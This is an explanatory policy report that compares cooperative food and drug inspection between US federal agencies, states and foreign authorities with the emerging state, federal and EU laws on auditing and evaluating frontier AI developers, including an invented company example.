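# Making AI audits comparable across states and countries: lessons from cooperative food and drug inspection

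## How federal and state inspectors divide the work

U.S. federal agencies write most of the rules for food and drugs that cross state lines, but state employees make many of the inspection visits to factories, warehouses and farms, and foreign governments' inspectors make some of the visits to drug plants abroad. A cooperative inspection program is a standing arrangement in which one government relies on another's inspections under agreed conditions. Governments in these programs have had decades to work out how to trust an inspection by someone who answers to another government. Governments that want outside checks on the developers of advanced AI now face much the same problem.

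### Two governments, one food plant

Two federal agencies split responsibility for the food supply. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers meat, poultry, catfish and some egg products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers nearly all the rest, close to 80 percent of the food supply. The USDA must inspect every meat product sold commercially, while most FDA-regulated food reaches stores without an inspector having looked at it (National Agricultural Law Center, 2025). The FDA inspects the plants instead. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires it to visit high-risk facilities at least once every three years and all others at least once every five years.

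Federal authority over food and drugs rests mainly on Congress's power over interstate commerce, while the states have a general power to protect their residents' health. A cannery that ships across state lines therefore answers to both the FDA and the state where it is located, and it usually needs a state license. In the *2025 State Food Program Resource Survey* (2026) by the Association of Food and Drug Officials (AFDO), a body of food and drug regulators, 70 percent of the manufactured-food programs reported that the state itself licenses and inspects every manufactured-food facility.

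The division of work depends as much on staff numbers as on law. In January 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in *FDA Food Safety Inspections* that the FDA had about 75,000 domestic food facilities on its list, more than 17,000 of them high-risk. It had 432 food investigators, who also have to cover foreign plants. State manufactured-food programs employ the equivalent of 523 full-time field inspectors by AFDO's count, and they made 75,782 inspections in 2024. About 50,000 of those were at food processors, and the rest included visits to home kitchens and delivery vehicles.

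Federal and state inspectors may both visit the same plant in the same year. Fifty-two percent of state programs do not count an FDA inspection as a substitute for their own. The two inspectors also may not check quite the same things. About two-thirds of the state programs had adopted the main federal rule on safe food manufacturing into their own law, some only in part, and another 15 percent had no plans to adopt it.

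### Four ways to rely on someone else's inspector

In the simplest arrangement, the FDA pays a state to carry out an inspection under contract. Federal food law lets the FDA rely on inspections by state agencies under a contract, a memorandum or some other agreement. According to FDA's *Contract Programs with States (Food)*, the agency has 48 contracts for human food, covering 43 states and Puerto Rico, at a cost of about $13.6 million (as of late 2023). There are more contracts than states because some states have more than one. In California, for example, the health department and the agriculture department each have a contract. A smaller program of 30 contracts, worth $3.2 million, covers animal food, and FDA's *Contracts* also lists programs for medical devices and mammography.

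These visits appear to cost the FDA much less than its own inspections, though the figures are not directly comparable. Dividing the $13.6 million by the 5,082 contract inspections that AFDO counted for 2024 gives roughly $2,700 each. FDA officials told GAO that an inspection costs the agency about $14,900 on average at an ordinary domestic plant and $28,600 at a high-risk one. But the years differ, the federal figures may include overheads that the contract price leaves out, and a state may well spend more on a visit than the FDA pays it. The states may also get the easier plants, since federal health officials told CBS News that state work is often confined to lower-risk inspections.

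Under a partnership agreement, the state inspects under its own law and the FDA agrees to use the result, or the other way round, and neither pays the other for the inspection. The FDA now calls this Domestic Mutual Reliance, which its *The BRIDGE Project* describes as agencies with comparable programs relying on one another's inspections, data and regulatory actions. In practice, a state can do this by changing a date in a database. If the FDA inspects a bakery in March, the state records the visit, counts its own next due date from March, and sends nobody in the meantime. Of the state programs that accept FDA visits as a substitute for their own, 73 percent keep their schedules this way.

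Information moves less well from the states to the FDA. Only 17 percent of state programs give the FDA data from inspections they make outside the contract, so the agency probably never sees the data from most of the roughly 70,000 visits it did not pay for. Two-thirds of the programs that do not count FDA visits said they had no authority or ability to do so, so unwillingness may not be the main obstacle to closer reliance. Only 23 programs answered that question, but the result suggests that some states would have to change their law or their systems before they could accept a federal inspection.

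In meat inspection, state inspectors can take the place of federal ones. The state's program must be "at least equal to" the federal one, meaning it must be as effective but need not be identical. USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) reviews each program at least once a year and pays up to half the cost, although the state agriculture departments' association, NASDA (2026), complains that the payments have fallen well short of half in recent years. Food Safety News' *FSIS and Arkansas sign cooperative agreement for meat inspection program* (2022) reported 29 participating states when Arkansas joined. In November 2025, USDA (2025) announced that Nevada had met the standard and would join the program. Plants in participating states may choose state or federal inspection. FSIS (2025) designates any state without a qualifying program for federal inspection.

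Meat from a plant under ordinary state inspection may not leave the state. To sell more widely, a small plant needs its state to join the Cooperative Interstate Shipment program, as Georgia did in July 2026 according to RFD-TV's *Rollins Announces New CIS Program Agreement for Meat Processors* (2026). This program has a stricter standard, requiring the state's inspection to be the "same as" the federal one. A federal coordinator supervises the state inspectors, and NASDA explains that only plants with 25 or fewer employees can newly enter. An older arrangement, which Congress created in 1962, goes further by having state employees carry out federal inspections, and the product bears the federal mark. Together, the meat programs sensibly give a state less room to inspect in its own way the more widely the meat can be sold.

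Inspecting drug plants abroad requires agreements between countries. Under mutual recognition, authorities assess each other's competence and then accept each other's inspections. According to FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, the agency recognized 392 routine inspections by foreign authorities in fiscal year 2025, 368 of plants in the European Union and 24 of plants in the United Kingdom. It recognized none in China or India, where its own staff made 397 routine visits to drug and device plants. The FDA approves authorities one at a time. That year it found five more European veterinary authorities capable of inspecting animal drug plants and was still assessing the others. The agreements do not cover medical devices.

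### How much of the work the states do

Estimates of the states' share of food inspections vary. GAO, using FDA data, found that states conducted about one-third of the FDA's routine food inspections from fiscal year 2018 through 2023. In a three-page funding request, NASDA (2026) puts the states' share at 50 percent for food processing plants in one part and "approximately 60 percent" in another. It also gives 70 percent for animal food, 90 percent for produce and 100 percent for retail food.

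Some of the gap may come from differences in what each side counts. In the period GAO studied, nearly one in three of the domestic inspections that the FDA counted toward its targets were only attempts, in which the investigator found the plant idle or out of business. Excluding these attempts could raise the states' share considerably. The term "FDA inspections" can also mislead, because HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the FDA's parent department, uses it to include state contract visits. NASDA was asking Congress for at least $200 million, which gave it a strong reason to pick the larger number. One-third is the better-supported figure, though it stops in 2023 and the share is meant to rise.

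Since 2025 the FDA has been preparing to hand most routine domestic food inspections to the states through a project called BRIDGE. It is testing the approach with selected states until the end of 2027 and plans to extend it nationwide between 2028 and 2030. The agency's deputy commissioner for food said it will keep foreign, non-routine and high-risk inspections, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026). The FDA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 sets aside $9.0 million for the transfer, but the National Association of State Departments of Agriculture wants $83 million.

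### One contract inspection from start to finish

For example, if a seafood plant on the high-risk list was last inspected on October 1, 2022, the FDA's tracking software gives it a "cover-by" date of October 1, 2025. The plant comes up for assignment some time before then. Managers from the FDA's regional division and the state agency decide which firms the state will inspect that year, following the priorities in the contract. Seafood is one of several specialized areas, along with juice, low-acid canned food and dietary supplements, that a state may opt into only if it has people with the right training and experience.

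The inspector reviews the plant's file and then arrives unannounced. Most of the inspection is spent walking through the building and watching the equipment, the process and the employees. The inspector looks mainly for significant violations, meaning conditions that let bacteria in or let them grow, or that could leave the food filthy, decomposed or contaminated with foreign objects. The inspector may apply the federal statute, state law or both. FDA officials told GAO that a routine domestic inspection takes one to four days, depending on the size of the plant, the type of food and how well the investigator knows the plant.

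Afterwards the inspector writes a report, and the state logs the work in eSAF, the FDA's electronic reporting system for state agencies. The FDA pays the state for carrying out the inspection. Under the agency's staff manual for these contracts, the state still gets paid if an observer on the visit judges the inspector's performance deficient, but the inspector must retrain before doing more contract work of the same type (FDA, 2025).

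Each inspection ends in a classification, and the FDA has three main classes:

- **No action indicated** means that the inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to justify further action.
- **Voluntary action indicated** means that the FDA formally records a violation and leaves the firm to correct it. At one seafood plant in fiscal year 2022, a leaking roof, dust in a refrigeration unit and crumbling concrete led to this result.
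- **Official action indicated** is the most severe class. A plant can land here for having no food safety plan where the law requires one, or for failing to train its workers in hygiene.

The next step depends on the class. A firm with nothing against it waits for its next cover-by date. After a serious finding, the FDA can return for a compliance follow-up, a narrower inspection to check whether the firm has made the corrections and whether they work. The department's inspector general has faulted the agency for making many of these visits late. In the meantime, the state can use its own powers. Nearly nine in ten state programs can embargo food, which stops it from being moved or sold, and together they did so more than 1,700 times in 2024.

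### The same problem with AI developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include models that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art, while several state laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it will help a user break into a computer network. An AI audit is an outside examination of whether a developer complies with the law, whether its safety claims are accurate, and how it actually works. An audit may include model evaluations, but Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluations cannot replace it, because risk also comes from a company's security, its decision-making and its internal use of models it has never released. A model evaluation is like a laboratory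 test on a sample from a food production line, while an AI audit is more like an inspection of the plant.

A cannery's address determines which state's inspector will visit. A frontier model isn't tied to one place in this way. Its developer can release it in every state and across Europe on the same day, and each government has its own residents to protect. Several states, the federal government and the European Union now want developers to be evaluated or audited, and their questions are bound to overlap. They may ask whether the model can help someone build a weapon, whether the company has protected the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it), and whether the company follows its own published safety policy. A developer may have to answer these questions several times, in different formats and for reviewers of very different skill. Two authorities could also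 reach opposite conclusions about the same model without anyone knowing whether the model, the test or the tester caused the difference.

"Audit" means different things in food inspection and AI policy. Food officials working under these contracts usually mean a check on the inspector, in which a qualified auditor goes along on a visit and records how well the inspector does the job. AI policy people mean a check on the company. A state's food audit results therefore measure the work of its inspectors, not the condition of its canneries. Calling the food version an "inspector audit" and the examination of a developer an "AI audit" reduces the risk of confusion.

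## What AI audit laws now require

As of December 2026, only one American state has ordered developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor, and that duty doesn't begin until 2028. California has written rules for the auditors, New York makes developers disclose how they manage risk, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. The US federal government has a voluntary testing scheme for developers.

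The Illinois, California and New York laws share much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions and thresholds. All three laws apply to models above the 10^26 threshold and put the heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. In Illinois, that means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

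### Illinois orders an annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section covers the framework, the report that accompanies each new model, regular summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to examine the duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The law firm Cooley describes the audit as a check on compliance with the whole act, which is broader than the text requires.

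The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first reports could arrive well into 2028 or later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but no state body approves auditors or checks their work. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards under that name, but AI auditors have much less guidance. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, calls a voluntary 2023 document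 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk. That document is a guide for companies and doesn't specify how much evidence an auditor needs.

Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. In their report, auditors must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls in detail, and explain their method.

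Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so they normally see no more of the report than the public does. The company decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those grounds allow. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The act exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters probably expected the state to obtain some.

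A company that skips the audit, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. These are small sums for companies with revenue above $500 million, though a public finding of noncompliance could harm them more by damaging their reputation.

### California regulates the auditors first

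The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of the three laws. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they may lawfully involve none. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California or New York law.

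In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements". SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to engage an auditor in order to develop or deploy a model in the state.

*AB 1405*, as published by CalMatters (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors must disclose the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited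 company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

The auditor's report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. The report must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. This information would be very useful to regulators in other states if they received it. The state can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, but registering mostly involves submitting paperwork.

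SB 813 adds a more selective status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, methods and independence. It must also determine when to suspend an IVO, considering factors that include cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but need not give them its findings about any company.

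SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards, as far as practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". The agency should also let companies reuse assessments they prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. It has not yet written anything, but SB 813 is the only state law discussed here that makes comparability an explicit aim.

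A developer might hire an IVO anyway, to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026) predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and called the two laws a first step toward the infrastructure for future audit requirements.

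### New York and Virginia

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature brought the act closer to California's law, partly by switching the definition of a large developer from computing power to revenue. Companies that only build products on someone else's model are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

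Unlike California, New York creates a new office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes this power alongside the act's detailed duties for developers. The act does not require audits. New York's lawyers would have to determine whether the office could require them by rule, but the state can at least use the office to develop the details without passing another statute.

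Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law. It imposes no requirements on developers. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Europe asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This applies whatever the company's revenue. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties are separate from the assessments the act requires for high-risk uses of AI, which Cooley compares with the Illinois audit.

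Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act itself does not require outside evaluators.

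The code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

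The signatory sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, along with any reports from outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary. A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show the Commission how it does so.

The duties began in August 2025, but the act let the Commission enforce them only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. None of the American laws discussed here explicitly lets a regulator test a model over the developer's objection.

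### A federal test behind closed doors

The federal scheme is the other one that examines the model directly. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the resulting framework was complete by its August deadline. The framework is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities. CBS News reported in September that the government still had not published it.

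The tests are classified. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no one outside can catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. This would add time and cost, and the results would still be secret, so a state auditor could learn nothing from them.

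### Compliance audits and capability tests

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that exceeds a stated threshold. A compliance auditor checks whether the company set the threshold, ran the test, reviewed the result before release and published an honest summary. In a model evaluation, a tester would instead try to get the model to provide that help.

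The Illinois act requires the first kind of check. A company could pass with a weak test if that was the test it had promised to run. The auditor might well notice the weakness, since the act calls for a detailed look at internal controls and forbids materially misleading statements about risk. But the act does not require the auditor to repeat the test or design a better one.

Each developer also writes the framework that its auditor checks it against. One company might promise ten demanding tests and fail one, while another promises three easy tests and passes them all. The second company would get the cleaner audit report, even though its model is quite possibly more dangerous. The penalty for breaking their own frameworks may even encourage companies to promise less.

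There is a serious argument for this approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify* that AI changes so fast that a government acting early may lock in bad policies, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. A test written into law in 2025 would probably be obsolete by now. California's SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, so that lawmakers can learn from it.

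Others want direct measurement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a draft of the bill, quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He would also let the government block a release. The draft would have created an "advanced safety standard", based partly on demonstrated outcomes, for judging whether a system went well beyond its legal duties, but the final law has no such standard.

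| Law or program | Who must act | Outside check | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance audit | Yearly from 2028 | Public and state, both redacted |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; more for large ones | None; must disclose any outside evaluation | With each new model | Public |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, not developers | Rules for compliance audits | Registration from 2029 | Audited company |
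| California SB 813 | State agency and IVOs | Voluntary risk assessment | No set schedule | State sees methods, not findings |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; more for large ones | None | No audit schedule | Public and state see disclosures |
| Virginia HB 797 | Legislative commission | None yet | One study | Legislature |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Capability tests by outsiders, for signatories, with exceptions | By model, with updates | AI Office; public may see a summary |
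| Executive Order 14409 | Volunteers | Classified cyber test | Before release | Federal agencies |

### One model release, six authorities

Tamarack is an invented company in San Francisco with $2 billion in revenue. In March 2029 it releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations in the United States and Europe. It has signed the EU code, and neither Congress nor the states have changed the laws. Here is roughly what it owes:

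- **Illinois:** a published framework and a report on the new model, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; that year's audit; summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months; and an annual disclosure statement with a fee.
- **California:** a framework, a model report and internal-use summaries on much the same lines. It owes no audit.
- **New York:** a framework and a model report again, plus a disclosure statement and a fee. It owes no audit here either.
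- **Virginia:** nothing, unless the study has led to a law.
- **The federal government:** nothing compulsory. If Tamarack volunteers, it may have to wait up to 30 days before giving the model to trusted partners.
- **The European Union:** notice that the model is above the threshold, a detailed report to the AI Office, and outside evaluations unless an exception applies.

Much of the paperwork the states require is the same. Tamarack can probably write one framework and one model report for all three states, especially since Illinois accepts the information as part of a larger document such as a system card (the technical report that usually accompanies a new model). Illinois's interoperability clause also lets a developer meet state duties by following a federal rule that the state has accepted as equivalent. Tamarack could use the same biological weapons tests for the state summaries and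 the European report, but the European report will also have to cover harmful manipulation, which is not on Illinois's list of catastrophic risks.

The laws rarely contradict each other outright, but some of their requirements are mismatched. Tamarack has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report one to Illinois or New York. It can meet all of these deadlines by always using the shortest one. The differing definitions cause more trouble. If thieves copy the model's weights and nobody gets hurt, Illinois does not count the theft as a critical safety incident, while the EU code expects a report within five days. Officials in Springfield and Brussels could therefore hold different but correct incident records for the same model.

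The federal test causes other problems. Illinois does not treat sharing a model for evaluation as deployment, so 30 days of government testing would not trigger the public report. Giving the model to a power company for use probably would, and Tamarack might then have to describe it publicly weeks before the public could use it. The Illinois auditor may also ask for the classified test results as "reasonably necessary" evidence. The act lets Tamarack restrict how auditors handle sensitive material, but it has no provision for cases where federal secrecy rules bar auditors from seeing that material at all.

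An auditor in San Francisco who checks Tamarack's framework for Illinois examines many of the same controls that Tamarack needs under California law, so California might treat the work as a covered audit and require the auditor to register. The two states' independence rules also differ. Illinois bars any financial interest between the company and the auditor, while California bars interests that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment and adds its 12-month rule for former employees. A careful firm can satisfy both, but Tamarack can't assume that an auditor acceptable in one state is acceptable in the other.

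No American law requires Tamarack to let an outsider measure its model's dangerous capabilities. The EU code requires this only of signatories, and only when neither exception applies. No state requires an audit before release. Illinois requires an annual audit, so a model released in March may be in use for most of a year before an auditor examines how the company handled it. If Tamarack's revenue were $400 million, it would not need an audit for the same model.

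None of these laws requires anyone to watch Tamarack's auditor at work, as food agencies do with their inspectors, or requires a second auditor to repeat part of the audit. If two auditors reached different conclusions about Tamarack, neither Illinois nor California would have a procedure for finding out why.

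## Holding inspection programs to a common standard

A federal agency that relies on state inspectors can watch only a few of their visits. To trust the rest, it has to judge whether the state agency has the legal power to inspect, trains its people, visits the riskiest plants most often and follows up when it finds a problem. The FDA and the USDA both review whole state programs in this way, but a poor result has more serious consequences in meat inspection. If a state's meat program fails the USDA's test, federal inspectors can take over inspection of its plants. A food program that falls short of the FDA's standards may lose a federal grant, but it can go on inspecting under state law.

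### The FDA's ten standards

In June 2000 the health department's inspector general urged the FDA to promote equivalence between federal and state food rules, inspections and enforcement. A committee of federal and state officials then wrote program standards, which are requirements for the inspecting agency as a whole, and the FDA published the first edition in 2007. FDA's *Manufactured Food Regulatory Program Standards* (2022), or MFRPS, is still current in substance because the agency and a national alliance of state programs agreed to change nothing for the 2025 edition, according to FDA's *2025 MFRPS Summary of Changes* (2025). State programs can also propose changes, so they help write the standards the FDA uses to judge them.

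The ten standards cover:

1. Regulatory foundation: the state compares its food laws with the federal ones, provision by provision.
2. Training: inspectors finish basic courses within 24 months and normally make 10 supervised visits before working alone. After that they need 20 hours of further training every three years.
3. Inspection program: the state ranks its food plants by risk and has written procedures for inspections, recalls, complaints and samples.
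4. Inspection audit program: experienced staff carry out inspector audits and check a selection of written reports.
5. Illness and outbreak response: the state can investigate an outbreak and trace the food back to its source.
6. Compliance and enforcement: the state sets out its steps from a warning to a court case, and reviews each year whether staff followed them.
7. Industry and community relations: the state plans how it will inform and consult food companies and consumers.
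8. Program resources: the state works out what staff, equipment and money it needs.
9. Program assessment: managers check the program against all ten standards and keep a plan for fixing the gaps.
10. Laboratory support: the state uses an accredited laboratory, or one with a comparable quality system.

The worksheet for the first standard lists parts of the federal food statute and regulations, and the state gives each one of four marks. A state law is "equivalent" if it refers directly to the federal provision. It is "equivalent in effect" if it has the same regulatory effect in its own words, or if several state laws together do. Otherwise the state writes "not equivalent", or "no authority" if another agency is responsible. A program can apparently meet the standard despite gaps, as long as the state finishes the comparison and identifies who has the authority it lacks. This probably helps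 explain how most programs could meet the standards even though many have not fully adopted the main federal rule on food manufacturing.

Several standards measure a state against its own procedures. Under the sixth standard, a state must take corrective action if its yearly rating for following its enforcement policy falls below 80 percent. A state with a strict policy and a state with a lenient one could both score 90 percent. Illinois's AI audit has the same weakness, because each developer writes the framework its auditor uses.

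The FDA reduces this problem by prescribing some of the content. A state may rank plants by its own risk criteria, but it must explain in writing how they protect public health. Its inspection procedure must cover 29 points, starting with a review of the last report on the plant. The standard on resources is looser. A state must calculate how many inspectors it needs, but the listed requirements don't oblige it to hire them.

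### From self-assessment to conformance

Suppose a state enrolls in January 2027. During the first year, its managers compare the program with every element of the ten standards. They find that staff check on recalls but have no written procedure for doing so. The managers record this gap in an improvement plan, along with the fix, a completion date and the person responsible, and update the plan at least once a year.

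The FDA makes its own assessments about 18, 36 and 60 months after enrollment (here, around July 2028, January 2030 and January 2032) and every two years after that. Assessors distinguish "implementation", meaning the state has the required procedure, from "conformance", meaning the state can show that it uses the procedure. A new written recall procedure would count as implementation, but conformance would also require records of recall checks that staff carried out under it. The FDA decides on conformance at 60 months, or earlier for any standard the state has fully implemented. If a program conforms and later falls out of conformance, its plan must also give the cause and the steps to prevent a repeat.

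The FDA expects programs that take its funding to reach "significant to full conformance" with its standards by the fifth year, according to its enrollment page, *Manufactured Food Regulatory Program Standards (MFRPS)*. Only states that inspect food plants for the FDA under contract, or agree to start, are eligible. An older FDA funding notice defines full conformance as having policies that meet all the requirements and using them as written. Because the expectation includes "significant" conformance, the agency can keep funding a program that falls slightly short of full conformance.

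In January 2022, 36 of the 44 enrolled programs were in full conformance, according to FDA's leaflet *Manufactured Food Regulatory Program Standards (MFRPS)*, which has the same title as the enrollment page. That figure is almost five years old, and enrollment has since fallen to 39 programs in 38 states. FDA's *Manufactured Food Regulatory Program Standards (MFRPS) Cooperative Agreement Program* (2024) includes Mississippi, New Mexico and Oklahoma among its grant recipients, but they are missing from the current list, while Louisiana has joined.

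Funding has fallen faster than membership. The 2024 fact sheet listed $9.77 million for 43 awards, or about $227,000 each. For 2025–2026, the FDA reports a total of just over $4 million, or a little more than $100,000 per program. If the two totals cover the same costs, the average program has lost about half its funding, just as the FDA prepares to hand most routine food inspections to the states.

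There is little evidence that the standards improve inspections. The 2022 leaflet reported that 91 percent of enrolled programs had a written system of inspector audits, 93 percent had written recall procedures and 98 percent had access to an accredited laboratory. A state without these would be hard to rely on, but counting documents and arrangements doesn't show whether a conforming program catches more contaminated food than a nonconforming one.

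### "At least equal to" in meat inspection

The USDA requires a state meat program to be as effective as the federal one, but not identical to it. Under FSIS's *"At Least Equal To" Guideline for State Meat and Poultry Inspection Programs* (2016), a state may add safeguards it considers stronger. It can also use its own inspection database if that database meets FSIS's requirements for alternatives to the federal one.

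FSIS reviews nine components: legal authority, inspection, sampling, staffing and training, humane handling of animals, compliance, laboratories, civil rights and financial accountability. The list overlaps heavily with the FDA's. Civil rights and financial accountability have little to do with meat safety and are probably included because the federal government pays up to half the cost of a qualifying program.

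By November 1 each year, the state sends FSIS a self-assessment. For most components, the state describes any changes over the past 12 months and supplies documents to show that the program still meets the test and can keep meeting it for the next 12. A responsible state official signs a certificate confirming this and promises to tell FSIS immediately if anything changes.

FSIS also reviews the state's program on site at least once every three years. It gives the state 30 days' notice and asks for a year of records, including positive tests for dangerous bacteria, recalls and enforcement actions. FSIS then chooses which plants to visit and names them at least a week ahead. State officials who want a plant left out must give a written reason, such as the plant being closed that day. If a chosen plant decides not to operate once the review has begun, FSIS picks another.

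A plant can clean up in a week, so it may look better than usual when the reviewers arrive. A year of inspection records is much harder to improve in that time, and FSIS also examines documents at the state's central office. The reviewers mainly check whether the state's system works as the self-assessment describes. They record a finding if a process works differently, is ineffective, or breaks a regulation.

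After the closing meeting, the state has 10 working days to present an action plan. The state has to look for the underlying cause of each finding. If it can't identify one, it must explain how it looked and why it expects its corrections to work anyway. FSIS checks the evidence that the state has carried out the plan and may make another visit before it issues a determination. The state can appeal.

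FSIS makes a determination about each state program every year but may visit only once every three years. In the two years between visits, a state on that minimum schedule qualifies based only on its own paperwork. This is a weakness, but the state has to describe its program in enough detail for a later visitor to detect false claims. Illinois has no comparable review of its AI auditors.

### "Same as" for meat that crosses state lines

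Under the "same as" test of the Cooperative Interstate Shipment program, state inspectors must apply the same requirements as federal inspectors. A plant must meet federal rules on sanitation, water and sewage, and have a compliant hazard control plan. FSIS checks the plant before admitting it. The federal coordinator then visits as often as the work requires, oversees the training of state inspectors and reports every quarter. If the plant breaks federal law, FSIS can suspend inspection there or remove the plant from the program, after which it must move to federal inspection.

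The stricter test makes sense for meat sold across state lines. Iowa's voters can hold Iowa's officials responsible for the state's meat inspectors, and under "at least equal to" any peculiarities of Iowa's program affect mostly people in Iowa. A shopper in Nevada who buys Iowa sausage has no such influence. Without a single set of requirements, officials in every receiving state would have to decide which of dozens of different programs to trust.

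States were slow to join the program. Congress authorized it in 2008 and FSIS launched it in 2011, but the first state joined only in 2012, as the USDA Office of Inspector General reports in *Food Safety and Inspection Service's Cooperative Interstate Shipment Program* (2025). By April 2025, 10 of 29 eligible states were participating. The federal government pays at least 60 percent of eligible inspection costs, more than it pays for ordinary state meat inspection, but money alone was evidently not enough to attract most states. One likely reason is that a state must run a second, stricter system alongside its existing one for the benefit of small plants. Still, the number of plants in the program has risen steadily, and federal payments rose from $1.7 million in fiscal year 2022 to $2.1 million in 2023.

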